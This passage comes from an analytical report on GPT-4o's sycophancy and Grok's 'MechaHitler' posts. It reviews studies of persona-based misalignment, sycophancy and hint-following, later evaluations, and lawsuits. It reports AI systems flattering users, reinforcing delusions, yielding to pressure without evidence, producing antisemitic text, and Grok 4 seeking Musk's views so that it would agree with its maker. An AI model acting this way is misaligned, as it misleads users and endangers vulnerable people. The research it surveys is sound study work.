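| Villainous web text by people, tidied up and paired with questions | 4.6% | 32.1% |
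| New questions and answers that a model wrote on the same themes | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote on random themes | 4.0% | Similar |

Training on text written by people mostly made the model incoherent, while training on another model's answers about the same themes made it malicious. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training attaches an existing character to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one, and that question-and-answer examples do this efficiently. They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text mattered more.

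Wang and colleagues got similar results when they trained GPT-4o on human-written vulnerable code and wrong answers. The toxic feature was not very active, and the model gave misaligned answers mainly when it had become generally incoherent.

A simple version of the critics' theory therefore looks doubtful. Judging by these experiments, training Grok on raw posts from X would probably have produced a good deal of garbled text, but its replies on 8 July were fluent and suited their threads. However, Musk's plan to retrain Grok on its own rewriting of human knowledge would have meant training it on model-written text. If xAI had used divisive posts as source material for that rewriting, the data would have been more like the data that caused harm in these experiments.

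Neither paper rules out that a model could learn antisemitism directly from antisemitic posts. Both studied harm that spreads from one subject to another, whereas a model trained on enough Holocaust denial might repeat it. The Vetter experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and at most 1,000 documents at a time.

A related theory is that X itself had become more hateful and had gradually affected the data for Grok's base training. Solomon Messing, a New York University professor who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that this could have happened but that nobody could be sure without seeing the data. A gradual change in that data also wouldn't explain why Grok became so much worse after a single update.

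### Was Grok's model at fault?

Messing thought a change in training was a more likely explanation than the "politically incorrect" line. He argued that a developer who wanted to prevent racist answers would normally do so in post-training, or at least use a second model to catch hateful text. Relying on just one line of the system prompt to hold Grok back would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He accepted Musk's point that users can manipulate chatbots, but didn't think it explained all the pro-Nazi posts. He made these comments before xAI published the three restored lines.

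thezvi had gone further, with his confident claim that the weekend's instruction would not have done anything like this to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. There is some indirect support for this. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, compared how well six companies' models detect antisemitism and other extremism. Claude came first and Grok last, according to Swindle (2026), in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. But recognising antisemitism isn't the same as resisting instructions to imitate it, and the League was testing later models.

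The experiments on open models make me less confident than thezvi that ChatGPT and Claude would resist instructions like Grok's. Models that almost never gave harmful answers by default gave them most of the time when a prompt assigned a suitable character. ChatGPT and Claude are probably harder to manipulate than those models, but nobody has shown how they would respond to the three restored lines at the end of a long antisemitic thread. That is a more demanding test than the single line thezvi had in mind.

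Even if he is right, Grok's model could have been at fault in two very different ways. xAI may have recently retrained it in a way that made it more hateful, or may never have trained it to resist hateful threads. Messing's remark about duct tape fits either possibility. In the second case, xAI could truthfully say that the model had not changed, but the model's weakness would still have been part of the cause.

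One could separate these possibilities by giving the same hateful threads and the three lines to different models.

| Explanation | Grok from before June 2025 | Grok from 8 July 2025 | Rival chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lines would corrupt almost any chatbot | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Grok never learned to resist such lines | Hateful | Hateful | Mostly decent |
| Recent retraining made Grok vulnerable | Mostly decent | Hateful | Mostly decent |

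Outsiders can run the test on rival chatbots that companies still offer. If the rivals also produced hateful text, xAI's account would look much stronger. If they didn't, outsiders still couldn't tell whether Grok's weakness was old or new, because that requires comparing two versions of Grok.

Grok's later behaviour can't settle the question either. Its quick return to normal doesn't rule out a fault in training, because Wang and colleagues repaired a model that insecure code had made malicious with only 120 good examples, and xAI could have made a similar repair in the same days as it changed the prompt. Soon after its launch, Grok 4 consistently answered "Hitler" when users asked only for its surname, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. This may have come from training or from search results, since Grok 4 could search for information before it answered,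 and by then the web was full of articles connecting Grok with "MechaHitler".

To test directly whether xAI had retrained Grok, researchers would need the weights (the numbers set by training) of the versions that ran before and during the incident. They could then give both versions the same questions and see whether anything like the toxic persona feature had become stronger. If they also had the training data, they could check whether xAI had used the "divisive facts" and in what form.

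Researchers would need more than the weights to test the three lines, because an old screenshot shows only part of the model's input. If xAI's logs are complete, researchers could give the model the exact text it received in the exchange where Grok named Hitler, then remove the instructions, the earlier posts and the retrieved material one at a time.

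## Tests of whether the models lacked judgement

The experiments with rewards and prompts don't rule out a simpler explanation for both incidents, which is that the models lacked judgement. ChatGPT replied as if nothing were wrong to a person who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls. @grok did the same when a stranger in an antisemitic thread asked who could best deal with a "problem". Anyone with good sense would see that something was wrong in both cases.

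In the strongest version of the shallow-judgement explanation, OpenAI did reward approval and xAI's software did add bad instructions, but these did so much damage only because neither model could tell when an ordinary rule, such as being encouraging or matching the tone of a conversation, had stopped applying. If so, the two incidents had poor judgement in common, and a model with better judgement would have coped with the reward and the instructions.

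Some of Grok's behaviour fits a lack of judgement well. thezvi thought that asking it to choose between "MechaHitler" and an antisemitic joke name was "not much of a trick", and that no other language model or normal person would have fallen for it. He also criticised Grok for answering political questions with great confidence just because it had found a source. He couldn't tell whether somebody had steered it towards partisan sources or it had trusted whatever turned up. The second would be a clear example of shallow judgement.

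### Ignorance, misapplication and pull

A model can give a bad answer for any of three reasons. The first is ignorance, where the model doesn't know that the answer is wrong. A model knows something, in this sense, if it correctly answers a neutral question about it. The second is misapplication, where the model has the knowledge but fails to use it. For example, it can list the signs of psychosis but treats a message full of them as a story about personal courage. The third is pull, where the model has the knowledge but a reward or an instruction leads it to give a bad answer anyway.

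Only ignorance and misapplication are failures of judgement in the ordinary sense. If an accountant knows a deduction is illegal but claims it because the client pays well, we question the accountant's honesty, not their judgement.

A neutral question can show whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge. If it has the knowledge but misapplies it, it should do so less often when given a reminder or more room to think. If it is pulled toward what the user wants, its answer should change with the user's wishes even when the facts stay the same.

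The tests show what went wrong in the model but not always why, because rewarding a model for pleasing users can itself teach it to neglect warning signs.

Philosophers have long distinguished knowing what is right from acting on it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes practical wisdom as the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act accordingly. He says young people can be good at mathematics but rarely have practical wisdom, because it takes experience of particular cases. He also compares people who act against their better knowledge to drunks reciting the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, because both can say the right words without being guided by them. Similarly, a chatbot's good essay on honesty is weak evidence of how it will respond to a hopeful user with a bad business plan.

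Aristotle's standard is stricter than the ordinary one. He thought practical wisdom requires good character, because cleverness alone can serve any aim. By his standard, an answer that follows a bad reward also shows a lack of practical wisdom.

Describing a model as pulled towards a behaviour doesn't have to imply that it wants anything. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the original idea of a sycophant, someone who is insincere for personal gain, assumes human motives. They also found that researchers have trouble distinguishing sycophancy from related faults.

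### The same quarrel from both sides

One way to test whether a model favours the person asking is to keep the conflict the same and change who describes it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues, who also ran the earlier study of flattering advice about conflicts, did this in *ELEPHANT* (2026). They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose 1,591 posts in which the forum had judged the poster not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. They then asked eleven models whether the narrator of each version was at fault.

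On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the quarrels. GPT-4o did so in 40%, its successor GPT-5 in 22%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 15% each. Larger models didn't reliably do better, since Llama 3 8B cleared both parties in 68% of cases and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in 67%. The test used the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, so the model already had this tendency before the April 2025 update.

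Ignorance does not explain this pattern well, because a model with mistaken but settled moral views would side with the wrong party, not with both. Misapplication is still possible, since a model that hears only one side may believe the narrator too readily, as people do.

*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), an audit done for a training course, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewritten post leaves out the worst thing its narrator did, clearing the narrator may be reasonable. Limiting the test to faithful rewrites lowered the measured sycophancy by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial.

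The scoring has another weakness as a test of moral competence. It penalises a model only for clearing both parties in a quarrel, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score without any judgement. A morally competent model should give the same verdict when only the narrator changes, and a different one when a morally important fact changes. ELEPHANT tests only the first of these. Its method also provides little evidence about the reasons for a verdict, and Wang suggests that the two permitted answers may hide quite different behaviours.

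Cheng and colleagues' other experiments help separate the deficits. They gave GPT-4o 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and compared its answers with the most popular human comments. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-4o did each thing than people did.

| How GPT-4o received the post | Validated the poster's feelings or views | Avoided clear guidance | Accepted the poster's account of the situation |
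|---|---|---|---|
| As written | +76 | +87 | +34 |
| Rewritten in the third person | +32 | +43 | +41 |
| As written, with an instruction to do less of this when appropriate | +92 | +6 | −43 |

When the post no longer came from the person it described, GPT-4o's excess validation fell by more than half. The events were the same, so it had been responding partly to the presence of somebody to please, as one would expect from pull. But even with nobody to please, it was no better at questioning flawed assumptions in the poster's account, which looks more like misapplication. GPT-4o seems to have had both faults.

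### Recognising flattery in other answers

A model that flatters because it can't recognise flattery should also miss it in another model's answers. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the answers in their study for validation, indirectness and other behaviours. On a sample of 450 examples, it agreed with the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time on every measure. GPT-4o could therefore identify this behaviour in other models' answers, though it often showed the same behaviour itself.

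GPT-4o had detailed instructions for this task, though, and only had to identify validation, not decide whether the user deserved it. It may be able to recognise validation without knowing when it is unwise.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested recognition using multiple-choice questions with correct answers. They collected cases in which two models gave different answers, along with each model's reasons. They then showed one model the other's answer, either as a user's objection or beside its own answer with a request to choose the more accurate one. The eight models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, were more likely to accept the other answer when it was presented as a user's objection, even though the argument was identical.

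Casual objections with little or no justification, such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", also swayed the models more than formal critiques did. Longer arguments persuaded them more often than shorter ones, even when the conclusion was wrong. A model that mistook longer arguments for better ones would be showing poor judgement. The effect of casual objections is harder to explain as poor judgement, because they gave the models almost nothing to judge.

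Other researchers have looked inside models for signs that they register that a claim is false while agreeing with it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues used only sums and simple facts that a model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with false claims. They compared the network's activity when a reply agreed with a true claim and when it agreed with a false one. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the similarity between the two patterns was 0.99 (1 is a perfect match), but by layer 25 it had fallen to 0.07. Strengthening the pattern for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims and barely affected its agreement with true ones.

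So a network can represent two replies differently even when both say only "yes, you're right". The evidence is limited because, without the researchers' intervention, the model almost never agreed with a false claim in these easy examples. The pattern may also reflect only that a statement is false, rather than anything about pleasing a user.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) gives a further reason not to infer a lack of judgement from the text of an answer. It studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that read only the answers identified the kind just 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Similar flattering answers may therefore have different causes, which can't be determined from screenshots of GPT-4o.

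### Whether reasoning helps

If a model fails because it answers too hastily, making it reason first should help. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 3,096 questions with correct answers, some with a misleading hint from either the user or "a Stanford professor". Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model followed the hint, out of those it had answered correctly without one.

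| Model | User's hint, direct answer | User's hint, after reasoning | Professor's hint, direct answer | Professor's hint, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

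Reasoning helped five of the six models, sometimes greatly. This is the best experimental support for the shallow-judgement explanation, since these models could reach the right answer and gave it more often when they were able to reason first. Ignorance also mattered, since in 23 of the 24 comparisons the study allows, models followed the hint more often on questions they had got wrong without it.

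Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more sycophantic with reasoning, and Feng and colleagues found that reasoning could also disguise sycophancy in other models. Some models made calculation errors or invented facts that supported the hint. On questions without a correct answer, such as everyday moral dilemmas, some presented only one side of the argument. Models followed hints much more often on these questions, which are closer to the personal advice that ChatGPT's users wanted.

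Reasoning also reduced moral sycophancy in Wang's audit. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cleared both parties in 49% of quarrels, compared with 66% for the company's V3. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found only a weak link between reasoning length and sycophancy. Longer reasoning went with slightly more sycophancy in some models and slightly less in others.

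*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) reports cases in which a model's written reasoning reached the right answer but its final answer agreed with the user anyway. These failures come almost entirely from a pull towards agreeing with the user. Having models criticise their own answers reduced the failure rate to between 7% and 9%. A separate judge that checked whether each answer followed from the reasoning eliminated the failures and still accepted 88% of valid hints.

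In Williams and colleagues' experiment on simulated thumbs ratings, by contrast, private reasoning hardly helped. The two sets of results are compatible, because Feng and colleagues tested models with ordinary training, whereas Williams and colleagues trained theirs on ratings that favoured bad advice. Reasoning seems to help a model that has overlooked a consideration, but a model with a strong trained bias may only use it to justify the biased answer. Nobody has published a comparison of the April version of GPT-4o with and without reasoning, so it is unknown which case that model was closer to.

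### Scattered errors and a consistent wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues separate scattered errors from consistent ones. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which might seem to favour shallow judgement as the explanation. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as scattered or more so on the hardest questions.

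The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, average error shrank faster than scatter, meaning that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

But Hägele and colleagues believed that their tasks had no meaningful fault in the training goal. When there is such a fault, they divide the bias into two parts:

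bias = (average behaviour − training goal) + (training goal − intended goal)

Better training can shrink the first part, but not the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first part is 0.1, the second is 0.5 and the variance is 0.14. The error is (0.1 + 0.5)² + 0.14, or 0.50, and variance accounts for 28% of it. If a more capable model learns the training goal perfectly, the first part and the variance fall to zero. The error halves to 0.25, but the model now makes it every time. Hägele and colleagues worried that a faulty training goal would dominate in this way, and concluded that research on such goals had become relatively more important.

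If OpenAI's explanation is right, GPT-4o's update had the kind of fault that these tasks lacked, so the study can't show that the model's flattery was a scattered error. The little evidence available suggests that flattery is consistent. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same quarrels to four recent chatbots three times, each time in a new conversation. In 91.4% of cases, a chatbot either cleared both parties all three times or never did, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Moral sycophancy was therefore mostly a stable response to a given quarrel, though these models were later than the one OpenAI withdrew. Nobody has published a similar measurement for @grok.

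### What the system-prompt patch suggests

GPT-4o improved after OpenAI's Sunday-night patch gave it new instructions without retraining it, so a lack of knowledge can't have been the whole problem. The instructions may have led it to use knowledge it had neglected, or may only have counteracted its trained tendency to please.

In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues first told models to be less validating or less indirect, and the models stopped supporting users even where support was appropriate. The researchers then added "when it is appropriate to do so", which should have let a model with good judgement tell the cases apart. Instead, the models tended to apply the instruction either everywhere or nowhere. GPT-4o became far more direct with posters who were at fault, but validated them even more often than before.

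OpenAI could have tested its patch by giving the model good and bad business plans and checking whether it praised only the good ones. If the model had just become less enthusiastic about all of them, the patch would have reduced flattery without improving judgement.

One remark by OpenAI gives some support to misapplication. The company said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier and hadn't made a primary focus. If OpenAI's training included few such conversations, GPT-4o may have had little practice at recognizing when to respond with concern instead of encouragement. This lack of practice can't explain the April change by itself, since people were already asking for such advice in March.

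### What the contrast between two Groks suggests

Grok's private chat reportedly kept answering normally on 8 July while the @grok account praised Hitler. If both used the same model, that model could still give decent answers, which counts against the ignorance explanation. Its behaviour would then have depended on the instructions, threads or sources it received, which is consistent with both the pull and misapplication explanations.

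xAI's statement, which Willison quotes, describes something close to pull. It says that one instruction led @grok "to prioritize adhering to prior posts in the thread" over responding responsibly or refusing. The word "prioritize" suggests that responsible behaviour was still available but had lost out. Not all of Grok's errors that day fit this description, however. When it matched a woman in an old video to a troll's name, it failed to check a claim, which is an ordinary lapse of judgement.

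The evidence for the contrast is weak, and thezvi qualified his account of it with "for now". Strangers could see everything @grok posted, while a bad private answer would become known only if the user shared it. Trolls also had more reason to provoke the public account. Nobody appears to have sent both versions the same provocative messages that day, and outsiders couldn't confirm that both versions used the same model.

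Even a careful comparison of two versions of a chatbot might not reveal why they behave differently. Klem and Peters compared how chatbots judged quarrels in their ordinary apps and through their APIs. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in the app, whereas DeepSeek cleared both in 43.0% of quarrels in the app and 82.3% through the API. The researchers started a new conversation for each question, so earlier messages can't explain these gaps. But they couldn't tell which feature of the app was responsible, since companies may add instructions, filters or other software there. Two versions of Grok could likewise have behaved very differently even if the knowledge in their underlying model was the same.

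Their results also show a limit of testing models through APIs, as most research on sycophancy has done, including Cheng and colleagues' test of GPT-4o. An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters summarise, found that GPT-4o was more effusive through the API than in ChatGPT, averaging 1.98 against 1.66 on a scale that went up to 3. An API test could therefore overstate or understate the sycophancy ChatGPT's users saw.

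### Is judgement that gives way still judgement?

Defenders of the shallow-judgement explanation may reject the distinction between misapplication and pull. If a model abandons a correct answer because a user writes "I think the answer is C", they can argue that it never had good judgement, only the ability to produce sensible text without pressure to do otherwise. Aristotle would largely have agreed, since he expected practical wisdom to show in a person's actions.

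But people's judgement also depends on incentives. A surveyor who wants repeat business from an estate agent may honestly come to see fewer cracks in the walls, and we would usually blame the arrangement as well as the surveyor. ELEPHANT shows a milder form of this effect in its comparison of models with people. On general requests for advice, people validated the person asking in 22% of answers and accepted their account of the situation in 60%, compared with 72% and 88% for the models. These people were mostly strangers with little to gain from pleasing anyone, so friends or paid advisers might have scored closer to the models.

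The amount of pressure needed to change a model's answer therefore matters. If a casual remark changes its answer to a simple sum, the model has poor judgement. A model that keeps its answer despite such remarks but changes it after heavy training on approval has a different problem, and more practice at spotting bad ideas would probably not help much if the reward stayed the same. Grok is a harder case because its restored instructions looked mild but were combined with hostile threads and persistent users.

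If "judgement" is used so widely that every bad answer under pressure counts as poor judgement, the explanation fits any failure and can't be tested against the others. It also doesn't explain the timing. GPT-4o became much more flattering between March and late April 2025, and Grok became much more hateful between 7 and 8 July. Neither company reported that its model had lost any knowledge or ability in those periods. OpenAI said it had changed what it rewarded, and xAI said it had changed what it told the model to do.

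## How ChatGPT and Grok behaved after the fixes

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's April 2025 failure mainly on what it had rewarded in training, and xAI blamed Grok's July failure on old instructions. Each company then removed what it had blamed. If the problem continued after that, something else must have contributed. An improvement is harder to attribute to the fix, because both companies also released new models and rewrote their instructions over the following months.

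### The restored GPT-4o

OpenAI went back to the late-March version of GPT-4o, which removed the reward based on thumbs ratings along with the rest of the April update. This ended the most blatant flattery. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that throughout the spring and summer, ChatGPT kept agreeing with some people who were losing touch with reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

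These cases don't show how common such crises were, or that ChatGPT caused them. OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have been ill without a chatbot.

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own in-house tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy among the subjects Anthropic covered. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o was among those more willing to help with misuse. Helping with misuse is a different fault from flattery, though in both cases the model gives users what they want when it shouldn't.

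Researchers at Princeton University tested GPT-4o more directly after its successor, GPT-5, launched in August 2025. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), they had another language model play a user with a conspiracy theory, symptoms of mania or a pseudo-scientific idea. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half with GPT-4o and half with GPT-5. For half of each model's conversations, research assistants copied the messages by hand into the ordinary ChatGPT website, and the rest went through the API. Two research assistants graded every reply for four kinds of bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back.

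In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o told the user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy". It offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials and then a fake company denial.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI's documentation indicates that both used the same model. If so, OpenAI's instructions or filters on the website were hiding part of a tendency that remained after the company removed the thumbs signal. This fits the insiders' claim that earlier training had already rewarded approval, but only loosely, because OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o again after the rollback and nobody ran the same test on the withdrawn April version.

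### GPT-5 and OpenAI's new tests

OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy when it released the April update, and sped the work up afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the technical document released with the model, presents GPT-5 as less sycophantic. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results. On a fixed set of messages resembling real ones, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering did better than both. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in real conversations fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

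The second measurement is the more important reform. In April, OpenAI's A/B tests showed whether users liked the new version, so flattery helped it pass. By August, the company was also using such tests to measure flattery. But OpenAI designed and ran both tests, and a percentage fall doesn't show how much sycophancy remains. If 10% of replies had been sycophantic before, a 69% fall would leave 3.1%.

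*GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that making the flattery less blatant was a large short-term improvement, but shares Steven Adler's worry that models may only learn to hide their flattery. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%. Nina Vasan's laboratory at Stanford also found progress when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 gave advice suited to a person's condition instead of just recommending a crisis line. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI had admitted in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges, and later said it had made them more reliable.

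### What outsiders measured

Kirgis and colleagues' results broadly support OpenAI's claim. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply, and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. It also sometimes showed poor judgement. When one simulated user took its advice to call a crisis line, then kept typing from an ambulance and the hospital, GPT-5 kept replying encouragingly as if this were normal.

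The two assistants who graded the replies agreed only moderately, and 14 conversations per model and route is a small sample. The results also depended on the date. Another researcher tested GPT-5 through the API in mid-August and found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model in early October and found the reverse. They attribute the difference to changes that outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI's 3 October update is an obvious candidate, if they ran their tests after it.

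Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem has lasted. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares models by release date. Every model gave more reasons for a participant's view than against it and, on average, flattered participants. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the study's baseline chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and OpenAI's later GPT-5.2. OpenAI may well have improved its models while the industry as a whole did not improve.

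The newest test covers models from both companies. For *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user insists, pleads or cites their own experience over five messages. A model fails on sycophancy if, for example, it drops a sound position without new evidence. It fails on support if it ignores or distorts what the user said about their feelings. Earlier tests often counted any sympathy as flattery, so a cold model could score well.

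With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy scenarios and xAI's Grok 4.6 failed 26.2%, the two lowest rates among the eight models tested. Repeat runs varied by 3 to 5 points, so neither was clearly better than the other. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate. The researchers also tried a prompt that put accuracy first and one that asked for both accuracy and warmth.

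| Model and system prompt | Failed on sycophancy | Failed on support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

These rates are higher than one would expect in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed. They also tuned the third prompt to their scoring rules.

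In 94% of the failures that the judge cited, the model went wrong only after its first reply, and the most common fault was giving in to pressure. No model refused to change its answer when the user produced real evidence. A few sentences of instruction removed most of the failures. The models could therefore usually identify a sound answer but tended to abandon it. This tendency looks like a result of training. If the third prompt works as well in ordinary use, a company could choose to reduce flattery without making its chatbot colder.

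### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August, but paying customers objected so strongly that it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had also done what its most vocal users wanted in April, when complaints made it withdraw a sycophantic GPT-4o update, but this time they wanted a model that was more sycophantic than the new default.

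Pressure to win users back grew in the autumn. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and said to staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder reported that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that month and that users could choose from personalities including a "friendly" one.

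OpenAI (2026) said that subscribers had needed time to move their work and liked GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A warmer chatbot isn't necessarily more sycophantic, as Pulipaka and colleagues' third prompt shows, but they used their own prompts, so their results don't show how ChatGPT's "Friendly" setting behaves. A company that aims for more daily users still has a reason to accept flattery if it comes with the warmth.

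OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT daily, so 0.1% was still hundreds of thousands. Programmers could still use the model through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

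### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Many of the people suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT agreed with a user who needed help. News reports often discuss these cases together with the April update, but that version was public for less than five days, and the best-known cases mostly concern other versions.

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Connection with the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, California | ChatGPT encouraged his suicide | None, because he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before it |
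| Stein-Erik Soelberg, Connecticut | ChatGPT intensified his mental illness before he killed his mother and himself in August 2025 | A few days' use at most |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication | She died in February 2026, long after OpenAI withdrew it |
| Mathias Habib, 15, Lebanon | ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about death between January and April 2026 | None, and GPT-4o had left ChatGPT before the most serious exchanges |

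Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and attributes it at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. If his parents are right, the model was dangerous before OpenAI added the thumbs signal.

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her dose of seizure medication and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). She died the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version and newer ones were better at recognising urgent situations. If the allegation is true, GPT-4o was still endorsing a decision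 to stop medication months after a similar exchange had helped to discredit the April update.

The Habib family's complaint concerns later models, and is as much about missing safeguards as about flattery. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's claim that Mathias asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life on 30 March 2026, and that OpenAI alerted nobody.

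Lawsuits against OpenAI were increasing quickly in late 2026. Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, and Florida had already sued in June. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. In California, many of the private cases are proceeding together as Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, and the lawyers expected four new ones to join. Bernard and Hendrix describe no verdicts, but the cases could still help show whether misalignment, poor judgement or company choices were responsible, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over records of how it trained GPT-4o and why it released the update.

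### Grok 4's surname and Musk's opinions

On 15 July, xAI explained two faults that users had found in the new Grok 4 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When users asked Grok for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had made it. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company".

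The surname fault was an after-effect of the first incident. Grok had called itself MechaHitler, people had joked about it, and Grok 4 treated the jokes as information about itself. This shows poor judgement, since a sensible model would not take its identity from a joke, but it doesn't show that xAI had misdiagnosed the original posts.

xAI said that nobody had told Grok to search for Musk's views, and that Grok had inferred from knowing who made it that it should agree with its maker. The habit therefore probably came from training, but xAI used instructions to correct both faults. It told Grok to provide independent analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity. It later added "even when asked" to the identity instruction, presumably because the first wording had left a gap. Such instructions can stop a habit wherever xAI applies them, but they do not remove it from the trained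 model.

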